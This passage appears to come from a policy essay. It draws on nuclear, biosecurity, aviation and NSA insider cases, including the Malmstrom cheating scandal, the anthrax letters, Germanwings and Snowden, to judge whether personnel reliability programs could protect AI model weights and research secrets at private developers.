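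*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes Sharif Mobley, who passed these checks. Between 2002 and 2008, he carried supplies and did maintenance at five American plants, with unescorted access to everything except their vital areas. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required his colleagues to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none did. In 2010 Yemen arrested him for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. He is not known to have harmed any of the plants, and keeping him out of their vital areas limited what he could have done.

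### Where reliability programs have failed

#### Sailors and marines at Bangor

Colleagues also kept quiet at the Bangor submarine base in Washington state, where 1,024 people were certified under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). In January 1989, an 18-year-old marine there shot himself in a guard tower after weeks of talking about suicide and claiming to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. According to GAO, other marines later said they hadn't reported him because he was always joking around.

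A year later Shyam Drizpaul, a technician on a missile submarine, killed two crew members, a shop assistant and then himself. Abrams recounts that shipmates knew he drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but his superiors were unaware of this. A Pentagon official told GAO's auditors that reports from colleagues rarely alerted supervisors to a problem. The Defense Department responded by making such reports an explicit duty.

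#### The missile officers who cheated

The duty to report colleagues made little difference at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana in 2014. Launch officers there had to pass a monthly test of nuclear procedures, and some of them shared the answers. The Air Force temporarily decertified 92 officers, almost half of the base's launch force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *92 Missileers Implicated in Cheating Scandal*. It suspected only about 40 of cheating. Most of the others had probably known about it and said nothing.

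The reliability program didn't uncover the cheating. Investigators found it while looking into drug use by three launch officers, according to Fox News' *Key findings in AP nuclear missile corps probe*. The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders used the scores to decide on promotions, so officers the Air Force had selected for integrity felt they needed perfect scores. The Air Force dismissed nine commanders and supervisors and stopped giving scores on the test.

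The scandal also showed how hard it is to do without certified people. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Malmstrom had to borrow missile crews from bases in North Dakota and Wyoming. An AI developer with only a few people certified to handle weights would need trained substitutes; otherwise, managers would be reluctant to suspend anyone.

#### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. At least 22 people fell ill and five died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Academy of Sciences committee later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the spores had come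 from.

If the FBI was right about Ivins, he doesn't fit the usual picture of a disloyal insider. Bunn and Sagan think he wanted to revive interest in the threat of anthrax, which would have raised the standing of his own vaccine work. They doubt that he meant to kill anyone. A search for foreign contacts or extremist sympathies would not have found him.

A search of his medical history might have revealed the risk. In 2011 a panel of psychiatrists and other experts concluded that his long record of mental illness should have disqualified him, and that anyone who followed up the available records would have found it. The panel reached this conclusion knowing whom the FBI blamed, and most scientists with a psychiatric history are not dangerous, but his illness was already documented.

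The case led the US government to consider a national reliability program for biologists who work with the most dangerous germs and toxins. It asked its expert panel on biological research, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), for advice. In 2009 the board advised against a new program. It found too little evidence that such measures work to justify the burden on laboratories, and feared they would drive scientists out of the field. It preferred strengthening existing checks, encouraging scientists to take responsibility for one another's conduct, and shortening the list of controlled germs or dividing it by risk.

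The government followed part of this advice. Since 2013, laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents on the list, including anthrax and Ebola, have had to assess whether people are suitable before giving them access, and to keep assessing them afterwards. Each laboratory designs its own procedure. This requirement resembles a reliability program, but it covers far fewer people than a national one would have.

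#### Germanwings and pilots who hide illness

On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner, waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, locked the door and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain could not get back in because airlines had reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of September 2001 to keep out hijackers.

The authorities knew that Lubitz had suffered severe depression during his training, but not that he had become ill again. French investigators found that he had seen several doctors in the months before the crash, and that one had recommended a psychiatric hospital two weeks before it. None of the doctors told the airline or the aviation authority. German law allowed doctors to break confidentiality to prevent a serious danger, but did not clearly define when they should.

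Lubitz had strong reasons to hide his illness. A pilot who loses his medical certificate loses his income and perhaps his career, and Lubitz still had a loan to repay for his training. In a 2022 survey of 3,765 pilots by the physician William Hoffman and colleagues, 56 percent said they had avoided medical care because they were afraid of losing their certificate. Participation was voluntary, so pilots with a bad experience may have been more likely to take part. Even if the true share is half as large, a strict medical standard is leaving many pilots untreated.

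European regulators responded partly by trying to make it safer for pilots to ask for help. Since 2021 airlines have had to give pilots access to a support program where they can talk to trained colleagues. Within days of the crash, regulators also recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times, but they later let airlines decide, and some dropped the rule. A second person could have opened the door for the captain. But the rule also gives cabin crew, whom airlines screen less thoroughly than pilots, regular access to the cockpit.

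#### The NSA after Snowden

Edward Snowden's clearance and his job as a system administrator helped him collect NSA documents far outside his own work. After his disclosures, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, promised a two-person rule for administrators. He also planned to replace about 90 percent of the roughly 1,000 administrators with automated systems.

The Defense Department's inspector general examined seven of the NSA's reforms in 2016 and found mixed results. The NSA had counted its administrators, planned a new way of organising their work and introduced stronger login checks for them. But it had not effectively cut the number of people with special privileges or the number allowed to move data between systems. Its software for monitoring privileged users was incomplete, and it did not consistently lock its server racks. The agency could not say how many people had been allowed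 to transfer data before the reforms, because the spreadsheet listing them had become corrupted.

In August 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had been taking classified material home for about two decades, including the three years after Snowden's disclosures. The NSA had more money, more legal power and a more recent warning than any AI developer has had, and it still struggled to inventory its privileged accounts. A company that wants to limit access to its weights should expect basic work like this to take longer than announcing the rule.

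### Bunn and Sagan's ten lessons

Bunn and Sagan wrote their guide for managers of nuclear sites, but took many of its cases from other fields. The table lists each lesson with one piece of their evidence.

| Lesson | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Don't assume your own staff are all loyal | Two bodyguards killed the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984, after her security chief had prepared for attackers from outside |
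| Don't rely on background checks | An employee of many years stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992 |
| Don't assume people will act on warnings | Army colleagues knew the violent views of Nidal Hasan, who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009 |
| Don't rule out conspiracies | Insiders worked together in about 10 percent of the crimes in one database |
| Don't rely on a single safeguard | Testers secretly defeated all 120 kinds of tamper-evident seal they tried |
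| Don't ignore culture and grievances | At one Russian institute, staff switched off a radiation detector every Thursday |
| Don't forget that insiders know the defences | Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his own name |
| Don't assume people follow the rules | Guards at the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee learned in advance which buildings a mock attack would target |
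| Don't look only for malice | The anthrax letters |
| Don't neglect plans for when prevention fails | A Japanese regulator discouraged a nuclear accident drill the year before the Fukushima disaster |

This evidence shows what can go wrong but gives little indication of how often. Bunn and Sagan picked memorable failures, partly from a 2011 workshop of experts, and did not count the organisations that made the same mistakes without harm. They describe their work as a guide to "worst practices", and its lessons are most useful as a list of things to test.

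A bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to open its vault. In 2004 thieves took the families of two managers hostage, forced both men to help and left with £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of taking part willingly, but a court cleared him. Two-person control, which AI developers also use, makes an attacker's work harder, but someone who can coerce one employee may be able to coerce two.

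Hasan's case shows why managers can fail to act even when they have plenty of information. Removing an officer took a lot of work, and his superiors knew that he would soon move to another base. His official evaluations were all positive. The Army had a phrase, "packaged for export", for giving a poor performer good reviews so that another command would take him. When FBI-led investigators checked on Hasan, they read those evaluations and did not speak to anyone who knew him. A manager at an AI company who quietly moves a troubling engineer to another team with a warm recommendation would create the same problem.

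The 2012 break-in at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant is the strongest case against trusting alarms. An 82-year-old nun and two other protesters crossed four fences and reached the wall of a building full of weapons-grade uranium. They set off several sensors, but a new detection system had been giving ten times as many false alarms as the old one, the cameras for checking them had been broken for months, and the guards had apparently stopped looking.

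Bunn and Sagan also quote security researcher Roger Johnston's estimate that at least 30 percent of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful. That figure is one expert's guess, but Bunn and Sagan's advice to look for such rules regularly and abolish them is sensible, since staff who meet one senseless rule may start to ignore others.

### Why a clean record proves little

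No public study appears to have compared people in a personnel reliability program with similar people outside one. The Air Force could have made this comparison when it changed the rules for its guards, because it first tried the new standard at six bases. But it used the trial only to see whether the rules covered every requirement and where they needed improvement. According to GAO, the Air Force had not yet reviewed how well the change had worked.

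Defenders of the PRP can point to the outcome that matters most. As Rowan (2015), in *A Perfect Record*, notes, there has never been an unauthorised launch or an accidental detonation of a nuclear weapon, despite several close calls. But such events might be so rare that none would have happened without the program either. If each person has a yearly probability r of causing one, and the program covers N person-years, the chance of seeing none is about

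**e^(−rN)**

Abrams's figures add up to about 1.65 million person-years between 1975 and 1990. If the PRP had no effect and one person in five million would cause an unauthorised launch each year, the chance of a perfect record would still have been 72 percent. At one in a million, it would have been 19 percent. A perfect record rules out a high rate of unauthorised launches, but it can't show that the screening kept the rate low.

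Other safeguards may also deserve credit. Nuclear weapons have coded locks, armed guards and two-person rules, and a launch needs the cooperation of several people. These safeguards could have kept an unstable officer from launching a missile even if the personnel reliability program had failed to screen him out.

The same calculation is even less reassuring for an AI developer. Suppose it certifies 60 people to work with its weights, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing them in any given year. Even if its program prevented none of these thefts, the developer would have a 55 percent chance of going ten years without one. It might also record no theft because it had failed to notice one.

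Developers could learn more from frequent events. A company could introduce a new rule in half its teams six months before the others, then compare how many people in each group refuse improper test requests, report their own mistakes or ask for help. These are only proxies for insider risk, but the company would have results within a year.

### How AI companies differ

#### Legal authority

A commander can read a technician's medical file because the government employs her and she consented to it as a condition of the job. American disability law bars private employers from asking applicants medical questions before offering them a job, and lets them ask employees such questions only for reasons closely related to their work. AI developers can hire firms to check references, court records and, in many cases, credit, but they can't search intelligence files or grant a security clearance.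 Federal law requires FBI fingerprint checks for workers at nuclear plants, which are also private, but no similar law covers AI companies.

#### Which posts to certify

It is fairly easy to list everyone with physical access to a warhead. A developer could do the same for model weights if it adopted RAND's limit of 20 people who may copy them. A list of everyone who knows an important research secret would be much longer, and it would change whenever researchers shared the secret with another colleague.

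The more posts a reliability program covers, the more disruption it causes. Between 1975 and 1990, the US military's nuclear Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) decertified about 4 percent of its members a year. At that rate, a developer with 60 certified posts would remove two or three people annually. If it certified 3,000 of its 6,000 employees, it would remove 120, many of them for drinking or a bad attitude.

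#### Foreign staff

Applying the PRP's citizenship requirement to all research staff would be ruinous for AI developers, because so many of their researchers are immigrants. It would be possible for a few dozen posts with access to model weights, though US law generally forbids companies from imposing such a rule on their own initiative. Civil nuclear plants run demanding reliability programs without a citizenship requirement.

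#### Turnover and the competition for talent

Military staff serve fixed terms, and no rival employer can offer a missile officer ten times the pay for the same work. An AI researcher can leave for a competitor at short notice, and California doesn't enforce most agreements that would prevent it, so a certifying official might have only a year or two to get to know her. She can also avoid intrusive questions by taking another job.

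Even the government has trouble filling its most sensitive posts. According to Press Enterprise's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries*, the NNSA had reached 2,000 employees after a record year of hiring in 2024 but still needed about 700 more, and security clearance rules restrict its most sensitive jobs to US citizens. AI developers can pay far more, but so can the companies they compete with for staff.

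#### Objects and copies

A count of warheads will show if one is missing. Nuclear material in bulk is harder to track, and Bunn and Sagan point out that thieves have taken some without anyone noticing. A count won't show that someone has copied a file, because the original is still there.

The difference also limits what decertification can achieve. A technician who loses her PRP certification can no longer get near a weapon, so most of the danger she posed is gone. A researcher who loses access to an AI developer's systems still remembers how the model works. Removing him may even increase the risk if it gives him a grievance and a reason to talk to competitors. A reliability program therefore protects model weights much better than it protects research secrets.

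### What developers could adopt, and what needs the state

The short list of posts is the easiest element to copy. A developer could define each post by what its holder can do, such as copy weights or change who approves access, and review the list each year to remove any post it no longer needs. Most researchers do not belong on the list, but system administrators and members of the insider risk team do, since Snowden and Hanssen both had jobs that helped them get around the controls.

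Two-person rules also transfer well. The military bans pairing two provisionally certified people, and a company could very easily adopt a similar rule that forbids two new employees to approve each other's requests.

A developer needs no special legal power to grant appeal rights. It could promise written reasons within 15 working days, as the PRP does, and a hearing before someone outside the employee's management, as the Energy Department does. These rights would make mistakes easier to correct, and they matter more at a company than in the military because employees who think the system is unfair can quit.

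Offering help without punishment may be the most valuable part of these programs, and Lubitz's case shows that it has to protect a person's income. The company could guarantee an engineer's pay and shares while he works on something less sensitive, and let a doctor tell the manager that the engineer needs a break without saying why. If a tenth of 60 certified staff needed three months away in a year, the company would lose the equivalent of one and a half people's work for that year.

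Other elements depend on the government. Only the state can check applicants against intelligence files, grant clearances or find out whether a foreign service is threatening an employee's parents. It could also require the same screening at every American developer, so a researcher couldn't avoid it by moving to a competitor.

Vetting at biological laboratories is a compromise between private vetting and a full clearance system. The FBI checks everyone who wants access to regulated pathogens against criminal and security databases. The law bars some people, including those with serious convictions and citizens of countries the United States classes as sponsors of terrorism, but most foreign scientists can still qualify. The laboratory then judges for itself whether the person is suitable. Congress could set up a similar check for the few people at each AI developer who can copy or alter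 model weights. It would catch applicants with a record or a false identity, but not employees who come under pressure later.
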